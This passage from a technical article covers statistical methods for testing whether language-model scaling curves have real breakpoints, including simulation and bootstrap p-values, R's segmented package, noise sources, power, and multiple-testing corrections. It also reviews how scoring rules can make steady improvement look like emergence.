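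A researcher can also compute the p-value without the Davies bound, using the same kind of simulation that can turn breakthroughness into a test. In each run, the researcher draws one random normal number for each model, runs the same search over breakpoints on these numbers, and records the largest t statistic. After 9,999 runs, for example, the p-value is (k + 1)/10,000, where k is the number of simulated maxima at least as large as the real one.

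The simulation doesn't require estimates of a, b or σ. Fitting a straight line removes any intercept and slope, so the researcher can set both to zero. Multiplying all the noise by a constant changes the estimated kink and its standard error by the same factor, so σ cancels. If the null hypothesis is true and the noise is normal with equal variance, the maximum from the real data is another draw from the distribution that produced the 9,999 simulated maxima, and is equally likely to have any rank among them. The test is therefore exact with eight models or even five, unlike the approximations that rely on large samples. This makes simulation the best default for a typical scaling study, with the Davies bound as a quick check.

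Physicists searching for new particles do the same, running the whole analysis on simulated data that contain only background. The simulation can also account for analysis choices that no formula covers. One search at the Tevatron, a particle collider near Chicago, scanned 5,036 distributions of particle mass. Grosso and colleagues explain that such searches repeat the full scan on each simulated data set and count how often the most striking bump anywhere is at least as striking as the real one. A researcher who picked the most broken-looking of 200 benchmark curves could correct for that choice in the same way. The simulated noise would have to be correlated across benchmarks, because the same models take all of them and a model that trained unusually well may do better on many at once. Grosso and colleagues also recommend stating which search the reported p-value corrects for, because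 a result that is impressive when only one curve was tested can be unremarkable when it is the most extreme of 200.

Simulation requires a lot of computation only when the p-value is tiny. At the five-standard-deviation level that particle physicists require for a discovery, a direct count would take about ten million simulated data sets. Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells reduced the number of simulations needed by combining simulation with the crossing argument. They simulate about a hundred curves, count upward crossings of a low level that every curve crosses often, and extrapolate to the high level using the known formula for how the number of crossings falls with height. Scaling studies that use a 5 percent threshold don't need this method.

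### Unequal noise and the bootstrap

The p-value is exact only if the noise is normal and equally large for all models. If it isn't, the researcher can base the simulated noise on the data. Hansen (1996), in *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified Under the Null Hypothesis*, showed how to approximate the distribution of the largest statistic by simulation, even when it depends on many unknown quantities. He applied the method to American output growth and found that chance might explain a threshold effect reported in an earlier study.

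In his later study of government debt and growth, Hansen spells out the steps for a kink. The researcher fits a straight line and keeps the residuals, the differences between the actual scores and the line. Multiplying each residual by its own random draw from a standard normal distribution produces an artificial data set with no kink. The researcher then fits both the straight line and the best kink to the artificial data and computes

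T = n·(σ̃² − σ̂²)/σ̂²

where σ̃² is the average squared error around the line and σ̂² is the average around the kink. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a T at least as large as the real one. Observations with large residuals keep getting large artificial noise, so the method allows for noise that varies along the curve. Because it resamples by multiplying, statisticians call it a multiplier bootstrap or wild bootstrap.

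Hansen tried the procedure on simulated data resembling his 218 years of observations. When no kink existed, a test at the 10 percent level wrongly rejected the straight line 10.6 percent of the time. When growth was flat up to a debt ratio of 40 percent and then fell by 0.08 points for every further point of debt, the test detected the change only 54 percent of the time. With twice that slope, it detected the change 98 percent of the time.

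A scaling curve of eight models gives the method only eight residuals to represent the noise, and its p-values are guaranteed to be correct only in large samples. The method suits collections of dozens or hundreds of models, which provide enough data to show that the noise differs between small and large models. For families with few models, simulating normal noise with an explicit assumption about its size is usually safer.

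### Why a jump needs a different method

Rice's formula works for a kink because the column (x − ψ)₊, and therefore the statistic S, changes smoothly with the breakpoint ψ. For a jump, the column is 0 below the breakpoint and 1 above it. S stays constant while ψ moves between two adjacent models, then changes abruptly when ψ passes a model and that model's entry in the column switches between 0 and 1.

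For a jump, the Davies bound gets looser as the number of models grows. Suppose n equally spaced models have no trend, and the researcher tests for a jump in their average score. Moving the split past one model changes S by an amount proportional to 1/√n. There are about n such moves, so V grows in proportion to √n. In the limit, the curve is as jagged as Brownian motion, the path of a particle buffeted at random. The expected number of crossings is then infinite, so the Davies bound puts no limit on the p-value. For a kink, each change is proportional to 1/n, so V levels off.

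The sup-F test runs the Chow test at every candidate split and keeps the largest statistic. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, derived the large-sample distribution of this maximum and tabulated its critical values, the levels a statistic must exceed to be significant. These replace the critical values for a single Chow test.

Researchers must leave out candidate breakpoints near the two ends of the data. A split there compares only one or two models with all the rest, and if the search moves closer to the ends as the sample grows, the largest statistic grows without limit even when there is no breakpoint. According to the Stata manual page for *estat sbsingle*, a common implementation, Andrews recommends leaving out 15 percent at each end when there is no better information. This choice affects the result by changing the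 critical value, as shown below at the 5 percent level.

| Share left out at each end | One coefficient tested | Two coefficients tested |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (only the midpoint tested) | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| 25% | 7.87 | 10.78 |
| 15% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| 5% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

The critical values come from Andrews (2003), which corrects the original 1993 table. Its values for tests of eight coefficients were too small, so a test at the 5 percent level with the usual 15 percent left out gave false positives 8.4 percent of the time. Andrews recomputed the whole table with 100,000 simulations instead of 10,000.

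A Chow test for separate lines tests two coefficients, so its F must be doubled before it is compared with the table. In a large sample, F must therefore exceed about 3.0 to be significant for a split fixed in advance, and 5.9 for a split found by searching the middle 70 percent of the data.

Andrews developed the table for economic time series, and it doesn't quite fit scaling curves. Boldea and Hall (2025) explain in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that tabulated values are correct only if the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the sample. Regressing scores on model size violates this condition when the models are sorted by size, because size is small in the first half of the sample and large in the second. The table is therefore correct for a jump if the curve is flat on both sides of it, but only a rough guide if the curve slopes.

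Economists have run into similar trouble. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's critical values perform poorly when the explanatory variables change slowly or the noise level varies, and that a wild bootstrap performs well in a wide variety of cases. Boldea and Hall recommend always using the bootstrap for these tests, even where tables exist. With few models and roughly normal noise, the exact simulation works for jumps as well as kinks because it doesn't require smoothness. But if each line must be fitted to at least three models, a family of eight still allows only three possible splits.

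### Averaging over breakpoints

All these methods keep only the largest statistic. In the example with statistics of 0.4, 1.3, 2.5, 2.1 and 1.9, the values next to the peak are also fairly high, and a test could use that. The tests that Andrews and Ploberger derived to maximize average power combine the statistics from all the candidate breakpoints.

The simplest version averages the squared statistics, which gives 3.22 here. The exponential version averages e^(S²/2) across the candidates and takes the logarithm, which gives 2.11. This puts more weight on the peak, so the candidate at 2.5 supplies 55 percent of the total, compared with 39 percent in the simple average. The simple average is best for detecting small changes and the exponential version for larger ones. Each needs its own critical values, which the same simulation provides if the researcher records that version's result instead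 of the maximum.

Stata's manual page describes the maximum as much less powerful than the averages, but in its own example, a model of the US federal funds rate from 1955 to 2010, the maximum has a p-value of 0.044 and the simple average 0.147. One example proves little about power, but it illustrates how averaging can dilute evidence concentrated around one date. Andrews and Ploberger (1995), in *Admissibility of the Likelihood Ratio Test When a Nuisance Parameter is Present*, proved that in large samples the test based on the maximum is admissible, meaning that no other test is at least as good against every possible change and better against some. Neither kind of test is better in every case, but the maximum has the practical advantage of pointing to a particular size, which a claim of emergence usually names. Choosing the test before seeing the p-values matters most, because running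 both and reporting the smaller p-value is another search.

In 2016, Vito Muggeo, who wrote the segmented package, proposed the pseudo-score test, a kind of averaging that takes less computation. It averages the columns (x − ψ)₊ over all the candidate breakpoints ψ, then tests the single averaged column. Because there is only one test, the p-value needs no correction for taking a maximum and comes from an ordinary normal or t table.

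In the five-model example, the averaged column is 0, 0, ⅓, 1, 2. Subtracting the best-fitting line leaves residuals in the proportions 2, −1, −2, −1, 2, which is exactly the pattern of a parabola. If σ is known, the statistic is 1.60 and the p-value is 0.11. So for these five models, the pseudo-score test for a kink is the same as the textbook test for a smooth quadratic bend, and a significant result can't distinguish a kink from a smooth bend.

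The package's manual page, Debian's *Testing for existence of one breakpoint*, cites simulations in which the pseudo-score test is more powerful than the Davies test when there is one breakpoint. It can be less powerful when there are two or more. This is a serious limitation for benchmarks because a curve that rises from a floor of 0 percent and levels off at 100 percent bends upwards and then downwards, and the two bends partly cancel in the average. The pseudo-score test suits a curve that is still climbing at its right-hand end, while the Davies test is better for one that has reached its ceiling.

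### Running the tests in R

The segmented package for R, a free statistical programming language, includes both tests. If a data table called d has one row per model, with columns for its score and the logarithm of its size, the steps are:

```r
library(segmented)
fit <- lm(score ~ logsize, data = d)
davies.test(fit, ~logsize, k = 10)
pscore.test(fit, ~logsize, k = 10)

broken <- segmented(fit, ~logsize)
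pscore.test(broken, ~logsize)
```

The second line of code fits the null model, a straight line. The next two lines test that model against one with a kink, using ten candidate breakpoints. The segmented command then estimates where the kink is, and the last line repeats the pseudo-score test using the noise level from the broken-line fit.

The most important warning in R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope*, the manual page for davies.test, is that the p-value can depend on the command used to fit the line. A straight line fitted with lm has the same coefficients as one fitted with the more general glm, but davies.test applies Davies's 2002 method to an lm fit and his large-sample 1987 approximation to a glm fit. The 1987 approximation produces p-values that are too small when there are few data points. For the GPT-3 addition scores, it gives 0.0003, while the 2002 method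 gives 0.036. With more than 300 data points, the function uses the 1987 approximation for lm fits too, but the difference is negligible at that size.

A researcher who models the number of correct answers as binomial has to use glm. The function then assumes by default that the only noise comes from the random sampling of test items. If two training runs of the same model differ by more than this noise would explain, the p-value will again be too small unless the researcher sets the dispersion argument to a larger value.

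The davies.test function prints a location labelled "best", which is the candidate with the largest statistic, not an estimate of the breakpoint. For the data on Down syndrome and mothers' ages, a run with five candidates printed 32 years, while the segmented command estimated 31.1. Muggeo advises against using the test to decide how many breakpoints a curve has, and suggests the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

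The manual page is inconsistent about where the function places the candidates. In one passage, they are equally spaced between the second-smallest and second-largest values on the axis, but another passage attributes this spacing to earlier versions. With eight unevenly spaced models, the positions can affect the result, so it is safer to list them through the `values` argument. The function also returns the statistic at each candidate in a component called `process`, which can be used to recalculate M and V.

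The main difficulty with pscore.test is estimating the noise. If a kink is real, the scores scatter widely around the straight line, and using that scatter as the noise estimate can greatly reduce power. The code above therefore repeats the test using the broken-line fit, which usually gives a smaller p-value. But a broken line chosen for its good fit may underestimate the noise, especially with few models. Boldea and Hall warn of this problem for the related sup-Wald test. In simulations with small samples, estimating the noise from the model with breaks produced too many false positives, so they advise using the model without breaks. For a family of eight models, a result that is significant only in the last line of the code is suspect. Simulating the whole procedure on straight-line data would show its actual false positive rate.

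The option break.type = "jump" makes the pseudo-score function test for a jump instead. Debian's page defines a jump as a change between flat stretches, so the option doesn't fit a jump on a rising line. For that case the researcher has to program the search and the simulation, which takes about twenty lines of R.

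## Choosing the models, the test items and the noise model

Simulating the search for a breakpoint gives an exact p-value with as few as five models, but five is close to the minimum for any method. Scaling studies have few models because each new size requires a full training run, whereas test items are easy to add. Making up for missing models with more items, or with models from other developers, can produce false breakpoints.

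### How many sizes a test needs

The kink model has four parameters: the starting level a, the slope b, the change in slope d and the breakpoint ψ. The noise level σ is a fifth if nobody has measured it separately. A family of three sizes provides only three scores, and a line with a kink anywhere between the smallest and the largest model can pass exactly through all of them. The scores therefore don't determine the breakpoint, and they leave no scatter from which to estimate the noise. The R function davies.test searches from the second-smallest to the second-largest size, which in a family of three is only the middle model.

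Three model sizes can be enough for a researcher who already knows σ, for example from training the same model several times, to show that the middle score lies further from the line joining the other two than noise would likely put it. But a kink, a jump and a smooth curve would all explain that equally well.

Four model sizes are barely better when σ is unknown. Suppose the true scores lie on a straight line and the models are equally spaced. If noise makes the gains between successive models steadily increase or steadily decrease, a line with one kink passes exactly through all four points and the test statistic is infinite. This happens 27 percent of the time, so the p-value can never be lower than 0.27.

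A significant result is possible but unlikely with five equally spaced model sizes. Under the Davies bound, the largest t statistic must exceed about 14 to be significant at the 5 percent level, compared with 3.8 for GPT-3's eight sizes. Eight sizes is therefore a more realistic minimum than five.

### A verdict from three sizes

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, judged emergence with fewer model sizes than this. They had a language model grade emotional-support conversations by 49 models on nine qualities, including emotional calibration, which is how well a model's tone matches the user's state. Before scoring, they predicted that emotional calibration would improve gradually with size, following a power law, and stated that a breakpoint would refute this. They concluded that the prediction was "definitively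 falsified" in all four model families they examined.

Their main evidence is the gap in scores between neighbouring models in each family, which they measured with Cliff's delta. This is the probability that a random score from the larger model is higher than one from the smaller model, minus the probability that it is lower. They counted a delta of 0.5 or more as emergence, and the largest delta in each family ranged from 0.53 to 0.91.

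A large gap shows only that the larger model is better, which a straight line also predicts. If scores are roughly normal, a line that rises by one standard deviation per model gives a delta of 0.52 at every step, so every step would count as emergence. The test needs to compare the gaps with each other, after adjusting for the spacing of the models. In the Qwen3.5 family, the sizes were 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and delta was 0.715 for the first step. If the family's maximum of 0.911 belongs to the second step, the gains are about 1.3 and 1.5 standard deviations per doubling, which is fairly close to a straight line.

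Huang and colleagues also fitted a power law to the three Qwen sizes. For most of the nine qualities, it explained 76 to 86 percent of the variance (R²), which they took as a sign of jumps. Three points are too few for R² to show that. Three random scores unrelated to size would reach an R² of 0.76 about a third of the time, and three scores from a true power law could easily fall below it.

Some Qwen models also leaked their private reasoning into the conversation, and the smaller ones did so more often. The rate was 72 percent for the smallest, 43 percent for the middle one and 28 percent for the largest. If the leaks lowered the grades, they would have made the improvement with size look steeper. When Huang and colleagues removed the affected conversations from a separate comparison of model architectures, the result for the largest pair reversed.

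Huang and colleagues report their conclusion about emergence as a side result in an appendix. They acknowledge that fitting a broken power law requires at least five model sizes, and they plan to add models with 1 and 14 billion parameters. Their data show that larger models were better calibrated, but not whether the improvement was gradual.

### One family or several

The models in one family usually share an architecture, training data and a testing procedure, so size is the main difference between them, but few families have more than eight sizes. Pooling families gives many more data points, but differences between developers can then look like a break.

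Suppose one developer's models have 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters and score 20, 22, 24 and 26 percent. Another developer's models have 8, 16, 32 and 64 billion parameters and score 38, 40, 42 and 44 percent. Both families gain two points per doubling in size, and the second scores ten points higher at any given size because of its training data. On a plot of both families together, the score jumps by 12 points between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

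No test can distinguish this from a real jump, because the four models in the second family are also the only four with more than 4 billion parameters. The researcher can avoid the problem by choosing families that overlap in size. If the second developer also had a 2-billion-parameter model, it would score 34 percent against 24 percent for the first developer's model of that size, and this gap would show that the jump comes from the difference between families. The researcher can then give each family its own starting level, which adds one parameter per extra family. If the families also improve at different rates, each needs its own slope. The breakpoint may differ between families too. For example, PaLM with 62 billion parameters succeeded at tasks where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models failed. The segreg function in the segmented package can fit a separate breakpoint for each family, as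 Muggeo (2026) explains in *Package {segmented}*.

Pooled models also provide less information than their number suggests. A flaw in a developer's training data or prompt format shifts all of that developer's scores together. For an average over families of equal size, the standard formula for the effective sample size is

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1)·r]

where N is the number of models, m is the number per family and r is the correlation between the errors of two models in the same family. Sixty models from ten families, with r = 0.5, are worth about 17 independent ones. The exact loss for a breakpoint test depends on how the sizes are distributed. Giving each family its own starting level removes a shift that is the same for all its models, but not errors that grow or shrink with size.

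The simulation must reproduce whatever correlation remains. In the wild bootstrap, this means multiplying all the residuals in a family by the same random number instead of drawing a new one for each model. The method then treats families as the independent units, so it needs a fair number of them. Five fine-tuned versions of one base model should count as one family.

### Noise from test items and noise from training

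A model's score would change if it faced different test items, and also if its developer trained it again with a different random seed. If the model's true success rate is p and it answers n independent items, the variance of its score is

p(1 − p)/n + τ²

where τ (tau) is the standard deviation between training runs of the same size. More items shrink the first part but have no effect on the second.

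Fitting a regression to individual answers leaves τ out. Eight models with 2,000 answers each provide 16,000 data points, and the software treats each as separate evidence about the effect of size. But all 2,000 answers from a model come from the same training run, so a run that went well improves all of them.

The table shows the consequences for a model scoring about 50 percent, assuming τ is 2 percentage points. The last column gives the false positive rate when a nominal 5 percent test for a breakpoint fixed in advance allows only for item noise.

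| Items per model | Item noise | Total noise | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 4.1 points | 9% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 2.3 points | 34% |
| 20,000 | 0.35 points | 2.0 points | 73% |

Adding items makes this mistake worse, because the assumed noise shrinks while the real noise hardly changes. With 2,000 items, a kink that is 4.1 standard errors from zero (p = 0.00004) with item noise alone is 2.0 standard errors from zero (p = 0.046) with both sources of noise included. Correcting for the search over breakpoints would then make it non-significant.

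Using a more suitable statistical model for yes-or-no answers doesn't by itself solve the problem that answers from the same trained model are not independent. *Change-point detection in regression models for ordered data via the max-EM algorithm* (Diabaté, Nuel and Bouaziz, 2024) develops a test for one unknown breakpoint that works with logistic regression, the usual method for such answers. In the paper's simulations, the test had the correct false positive rate and strong power, but it assumes that observations are independent.

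The safest approach is to give each model a single row in the data. The scatter of the scores around the fitted line then includes both kinds of noise, so there is no need to know τ. If the budget allows, training some of the smaller models several times gives a direct estimate of τ. But larger models may vary more or less than small ones, and on some tasks the runs split into successes and failures, which a normal distribution describes badly.

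Item noise also differs between models on the same curve. For GPT-3's two-digit addition, with 2,000 problems per model, item noise is about 0.3 points for the smallest model, which scored 2 percent, and 1.1 points for the one that scored 55.5 percent. A researcher can allow for this by weighting each score by one over its total variance and simulating each score with its own amount of noise. The formula wrongly gives an item noise of zero when a model gets every item wrong or every item right.

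Whether all the item noise belongs in the test depends on the claim. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, study a different kind of scaling curve, which plots accuracy against the number of answers a model samples per question, but the way they split the variance applies to any benchmark. If pₓ is the chance of a correct answer to question x, then

p(1 − p) = average of pₓ(1 − pₓ) + variance of pₓ

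The average is the within-question part, which arises because a model may answer the same question differently on a second try. The variance is the between-question part, which comes from the chance selection of questions. In their data, with 64 sampled answers per question, about three quarters of the total lay between questions.

If the claim is about one fixed benchmark, only the within-question part counts, because every model is tested on the same questions. With the same three-to-one split, the item noise for 2,000 questions would fall from 1.1 to about 0.6 points. If the claim is about arithmetic in general, the between-question part counts too. It affects all the models at once, because a list with unusually many problems of similar difficulty can make every family's curve steeper around the model size that is just large enough to solve them. Neither part includes the variation between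 training runs.

### Power

A breakpoint test detects a kink more easily if the kink is large relative to the noise, but the range of model sizes and the position of the kink matter just as much. The table gives the power of the pseudo-score test at the 5 percent level for a slope that increases by 4 points per doubling, for instance from 1 to 5. The sizes are equally spaced on the logarithmic axis. The total noise is assumed to be known and is 2 points unless stated otherwise.

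| Design | Position of the kink | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 models, each twice the size of the last | middle | 87% |
| Same 8 models | two doublings below the largest | 64% |
| Same 8 models | one doubling below the largest | 19% |
| Same 8 models, noise of 4 points | middle | 34% |
| 5 models over the same range | middle | 80% |
| 15 models over the same range | middle | 98% |
| 8 models over half the range | middle | 34% |

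Halving the range lowers power as much as doubling the noise does. Using five models instead of eight over the same range lowers it much less, but only if the noise level is known, because five scores are too few to estimate it from. Even with eight models, estimating the noise raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 to about 2.5 and lowers every figure in the table.

A kink is hardest to detect near the largest model, which is where emergence is often claimed. Wei and colleagues, for example, put GPT-3's arithmetic jump at the second-largest of its eight sizes. In the table's example, even a test given the kink's location in advance would have only 33 percent power if the kink were one doubling below the largest model. Training more small models would help a little, but even an unlimited number would raise the power only to 52 percent, because only one score lies beyond the kink.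 The only good remedy is to train larger models, which is also the most expensive option.

Gurdogan and Menz (2026), in *A Sharp Signal-to-Noise Threshold for Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Breakpoint Estimation*, prove a related result for long series in which the variances and correlations of several quantities change at one point. Their method is sure to find the break, given enough data, if the difference between the two sides exceeds the fluctuation within each side by a factor of at least

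1 / (2√(θ(1 − θ)))

where θ is the fraction of the series before the break. Below that threshold, the method can fail. The factor is 1 for a break in the middle and 1.4 for one six sevenths of the way along. For the eight models above, a kink at that position has to be 2.9 times as large as one in the middle to be equally detectable. The penalty is greater for a kink because its effect starts at zero and needs room to grow.

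The pwr.seg function in the segmented package calculates power based on the pseudo-score test. An example in Muggeo's manual has 219 equally spaced observations and a kink in the middle that raises the expected value at the right-hand end by 1.5 times the noise. Power is then about 70 percent at the function's default significance level of 1 percent. No model family has 219 sizes, so a scaling study can realistically detect only much larger changes. In the first row of the table, the kink adds 14 points to the largest model's score, or seven times the noise. The function accepts a study's actual model sizes, so a researcher can check the power before training any models.

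### A search for emergence in software engineering

Low power matters most when a study finds no effect. O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, looked for emergence in CodeGen, a family of models trained to write code, and found none. They tested models with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters on fixing bugs, translating Java into C# and writing descriptions of code changes. Each task had 100 test cases. They scored the answers by exact match and by measures that give partial credit for similarity to a reference answer.

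For each task, prompt and scoring rule, they fitted a straight line to the four scores and calculated the typical distance between the scores and the line. They counted a distance above 0.10 as emergence, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. They had set this cut-off before testing by comparing invented smooth and emergent curves. Nearly all the distances were below 0.06. Two, both from a version of the bug-fixing task with altered inputs, exceeded 0.10 on one of the two distance measures, but there the largest model did worse than the smaller ones because it had started writing comments where the test expected code.

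The cut-off is too lenient to rule out emergence. If the first three models scored 0 and the largest scored 65 percent, the typical distance from the line would be 0.08 or 0.096, depending on the measure, and the result would count as "non-emergent". One reason is that O'Brien and colleagues used a linear axis, on which the largest model lies far to the right of the others and pulls the line towards its score. An error in their worked example hides how small the distances can be. They calculate a distance of 0.032 for scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 percent, but the correct value is 0.0012, as their own results table shows.

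A breakpoint test would not have done better with these data. Given the spacing of the four CodeGen sizes on a logarithmic axis, the p-value for a kink can't be lower than about 0.20 if the noise has to be estimated from the scores. O'Brien and colleagues resampled the models' answers to see how much the scores varied, which captures item noise but not the variation between training runs.

Most of the models were also too weak at these tasks for the curves to show much change. Exact-match scores were at or near zero everywhere, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that earlier reports of emergence involved models with tens of billions of parameters or more. Much larger models now routinely fix bugs and translate code. The study supports the narrower conclusion that these abilities did not change dramatically in this model family below 16 billion parameters.

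### Choosing which curves to test

Even a well-designed test produces false positives when it is run on many tasks. If a researcher tests 204 BIG-Bench tasks at the 5 percent level and none of the curves has a break, about ten will still appear to have one.

Testing only the curves that look sudden makes this worse. Suppose no curve has a real break, and the researcher tests only the 20 of the 204 that look most broken. Those 20 will include nearly all of the ten or so false positives, so about half of the tests will be significant. The correction must therefore count every curve the researcher looked at, not just the 20 tested.

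The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, requires each of the 204 p-values to be below 0.05/204, or about 0.00025, to count as significant. With GPT-3's eight sizes, this raises the threshold for the largest t statistic from 3.8 to about 16. Two-digit addition, at 4.25, is far below that. Few real breaks would reach it, so a search through hundreds of tasks with a single small family of models is unlikely to prove that any particular task has a break.

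A researcher who can accept a few false positives among many discoveries can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one below 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. That result and all those before it count as significant. With 204 tests, the threshold for the tenth-smallest p-value is about 0.0025. On average, at most 5 percent of the discoveries will be false if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. This condition may not hold, because the same models are scored on every benchmark. Dividing the thresholds by a further 5.9 makes the guarantee hold for any kind of dependence.

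Simulating the entire search accounts for the dependence directly. Huang and colleagues did a version of this for their main result, which compared successive generations of models rather than sizes. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1, on a ten-point scale, at holding back unwanted advice. They had picked this drop from 198 combinations of model pairs and graded qualities, so they simulated 198 changes of pure noise, 5,000 times, and recorded the largest change each time. The largest was typically about 1.7 points and reached 2.44 in only 13 simulations, giving a p-value of 0.0026. They assumed that every combination was as noisy as the one they had picked, and they plan to use each combination's actual noise instead.

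Reading a breakpoint off a single plotted curve is also a form of selection. Sarkar and Baichoo make this point about choosing how many answers to sample, arguing that someone who picks a point after seeing the whole curve needs error bars that hold for all the points at once. If eight models have independent 95 percent intervals, all eight intervals contain their true values only 66 percent of the time. Widening each interval from 1.96 to 2.73 standard errors on each side brings this back to 95 percent.

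New data can replace a correction for the search, but only if they are independent of the data used to find the break. A researcher might find a break using half of the test items and confirm it with the other half. This guards against chance effects from the choice of items but not from the training runs, because both halves use the same trained models. A fairer check is to name the task, the scoring rule and the expected breakpoint, and then test a model family not used in the search.

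## How the scoring rule creates or removes a breakpoint

The null hypothesis of a breakpoint test is a straight line, but a scaling curve that is straight under one scoring rule is usually bent under another. Schaeffer and colleagues based their case against emergence on this fact. They showed that models improving at a steady rate can produce an exact-match curve that appears to have a breakpoint. A test on that curve would correctly reject the straight line, but it would be a mistake to conclude that something had changed in the models.

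### From loss per token to exact match

Suppose that a model's loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power of its size:

loss = (N/c)^(−α)

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so the model gets the token right with probability e^(−loss). If the answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right independently of the others, its exact-match accuracy is

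accuracy = exp(−L·loss)

Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and taking the logarithm again gives

log(−log accuracy) = log L + α·log c − α·log N

Values on this scale fall as models improve, and the scaling curve is a straight line in log N with slope −α. Answer length appears only in the term log L, so a longer answer shifts the line without changing its slope.

On the accuracy scale, the same line becomes an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, rises, and levels off near 100 percent. An answer k times as long needs a model k^(1/α) times as large to reach the same accuracy, a factor that *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) also derives. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes longer chains of steps as having sharper thresholds. With a power-law loss, however, the curves for long and short answers are equally steep on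 a logarithmic axis, and the curve for the long answer is only shifted toward larger models. It can look sharper because a study covers a limited range of sizes, which may include only the upper part of the curve for a one-token answer but both the flat start and the rise for a long one.

### Five models under three scores

In the example below, each model is larger than the last by the same factor, and the loss per token halves at every step. The answer has five tokens.

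| Model | Loss per token | Share of tokens right | Exact match | log(−log exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.202 | 0.0003 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.449 | 0.018 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.670 | 0.135 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.819 | 0.368 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.607 | −0.69 |

Under exact match, a kink at the middle model has a t statistic of 5.1 with two degrees of freedom, which gives an ordinary p-value of 0.036. Adding the kink raises R² from 0.91 to 0.99.

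Correcting for the search over breakpoints does not solve the problem. A search that also allows breakpoints between the models finds one about halfway between the second and third, where the broken line fits almost perfectly. The t statistic there is 86, and the Davies bound is 0.008. The correction protects against mistaking noise for a kink, but this example contains no noise, and a straight line is the wrong shape for these scores.

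Partial credit produces the opposite result. The share of correct tokens rises quickly and then levels off, so a kink at the middle model has a t statistic of −5.5, which suggests that progress slowed. In the last column, the values fall by 0.69 at every step and there is no kink. Progress across the same five models therefore speeds up, slows down or stays steady, depending on the score.

A smooth scoring rule can turn a straight line only into a smooth bend, not a kink, but five points are too few to tell the two apart. A rule with a hard cut-off can create a true jump. *Finite Certificates* proves that a score that records only whether a quantity has passed a threshold jumps when the quantity crosses it, even if the quantity changes in arbitrarily small steps.

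### What Schaeffer and colleagues tested

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic, using the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's API, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed flat and then rose steeply as the models got larger. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. As answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length, which is what the derivation predicts.

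The experiment shows that small models make progress that exact match does not detect, but it is weaker evidence that this progress has no breakpoint. Four model sizes are too few to distinguish a breakpoint from a smooth curve, and none of the four is between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, where most of GPT-3's improvement on three-digit addition occurred.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined published BIG-Bench results. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules showed possible emergence by the emergence score, and 4 did in a set of hand-labelled curves. The paper then rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had looked emergent under the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. It used the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth, and the sudden rises disappeared. The rescoring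 is more convincing than the count of scoring rules because it holds the task and the models fixed. The count depends partly on how often the benchmark uses each rule. If most tasks use exact match or multiple choice, most emergent curves will appear under those rules whatever the cause.

Finally, they produced emergence on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported it. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the curve was flat and then steep. Networks that classified handwritten characters gave a similar curve when a sequence of images earned credit only if every label in it was correct. These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create the appearance of emergence, but they can't show that scoring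 rules caused the language results.

Schaeffer and colleagues weakened their claim between the preprint and the published paper. The preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The published version says it is possibly responsible for some of them, and adds that nothing in the paper rules out real ones. Schaeffer went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a Stanford HAI news article, saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Arithmetic scores from four models and a reanalysis of one benchmark are weak evidence for such a broad forecast.

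### When a small test set records zero

The smallest model in the five-model example has a true accuracy of 0.0003, or about one correct answer in 3,000. On a test of 200 items it would score zero 94 percent of the time, and on 2,000 items it would score zero about half the time. The test would need about 9,000 items to give the model a 95 percent chance of at least one correct answer.

A score of zero also becomes infinite on the log(−log) scale. A common workaround is to replace it with half a correct answer. On a 200-item test, this would give the smallest model a value of 1.79 instead of its true 2.08. The first step in the last column of the table would then be 0.40, followed by steps of 0.69, so the workaround would create a kink on the one scale where the curve has none. Dropping the model avoids this but removes evidence about how the curve begins.

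Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems for their two arithmetic tasks and found that all four GPT-3 models did better than chance. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let each model try each problem many more times rather than adding problems. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a problem until one or two are correct, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, it can detect success rates of about 0.00001.

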